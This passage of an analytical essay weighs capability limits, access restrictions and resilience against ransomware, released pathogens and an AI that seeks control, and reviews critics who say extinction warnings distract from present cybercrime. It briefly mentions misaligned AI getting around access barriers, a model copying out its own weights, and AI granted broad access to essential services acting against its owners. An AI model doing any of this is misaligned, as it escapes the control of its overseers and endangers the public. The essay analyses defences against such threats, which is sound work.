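Resilience means assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting the harm they do. The case for it does not depend on who the attacker is or how intelligent they are, so people who otherwise disagree can support it. It appeals especially to those who see AI as a normal technology. The August letter takes this approach when it calls for fixing old weaknesses, replacing insecure systems and funding hospitals and water utilities that cannot afford security staff. TechInformed notes that the letter sets no deadlines, binding requirements or sums of money. Signing it therefore does not commit anyone to pay for these measures.

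Resilience against pathogens would include early detection, better masks, faster vaccines and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air. Amodei expects only limited help from these once a virus is spreading. Resilience helps least against a disaster that nobody survives.

The remedies work differently against different threats:

| | Ransomware at a hospital | A released pathogen | An AI that seeks control |
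|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit capability** | Too late if criminals already have good enough models | Helps if today's models give attackers too little help | The most direct protection, if countries keep to it |
| **Restrict access** | Fewer permissions, stronger logins | DNA screening, filters on AI models | Works until the AI finds a way around |
| **Build resilience** | Backups and paper procedures | Vaccines and cleaner air, probably too slow to prevent many deaths | Helps only while people still run essential services |

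The evidence does not justify certainty about whether intelligence always wins. Somebody sure that it does would care mostly about the top right-hand cell, while somebody sure that it doesn't could leave that cell to other people. For anyone who is unsure, restricting access and building resilience are worth doing now, because organisations can start without an international agreement. These measures would also allow time to negotiate a limit if AI systems began to get past the barriers.

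### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many security specialists say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from attacks that are already happening. They include Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of a Financial Times article. He thinks the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. He also thinks defence is possible but doesn't expect it to happen.

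European critics made the same complaint to Politico in September 2026, the week after leaders of 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Enikos reports that they worry governments will apply the wrong solution to the wrong problem. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped WannaCry, said that AI companies' catastrophe stories leave out how hackers actually behave. He has a point, because anyone who proposes a scenario in which AI breaks into everything at once has to explain why the attacker isn't caught, how it reaches offline systems, and how it keeps going once the first victims respond.

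Some of the critics have commercial interests. Dragos and Bugcrowd sell protection against the threat their chief executives put first, just as AI companies may benefit when people think their models are nearly all-powerful. These interests don't show that either side is wrong.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested part of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe whichever headlines they read. This is good evidence that worrying more about one risk need not mean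 worrying less about another. It is weaker evidence about ministers and security budgets, since a meeting or a dollar spent on one problem isn't available for another.

The critics' strongest argument is that present harms are certain. "It's the humans that we need to watch out for," the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told CTV News. CTV also cites an IBM estimate that AI drove one in four data breaches between February 2025 and March 2026. The FBI counted more than $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to cybercrime that year. For now, then, most of the money would be lost even without AI.

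Those who worry about extinction can reply that many defences work against both human attackers and misaligned AI. Giving AI agents fewer permissions makes a company harder for criminals to rob and for a misaligned agent to exploit. Protecting a model's weights from foreign spies also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out. Malwarebytes, which sells consumer security software, similarly says that independent testing, transparency and limits on risky autonomous uses should address present crime too. Support for the FRONTIER Act suggests that this approach can work politically, since one supporter came to it because of hacking and another because of an escaped AI.

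The overlap has limits, and in one place the two aims conflict. The signatories of the August letter want to deploy capable AI inside hospitals, water utilities and other essential services to find flaws and help fix them. To do that well, the AI needs broad access to the systems it protects. Granting that access is probably worth the risk when the threat is today's criminals, but it would also give a future AI that might act against its owners the access it would otherwise have to gain for itself.
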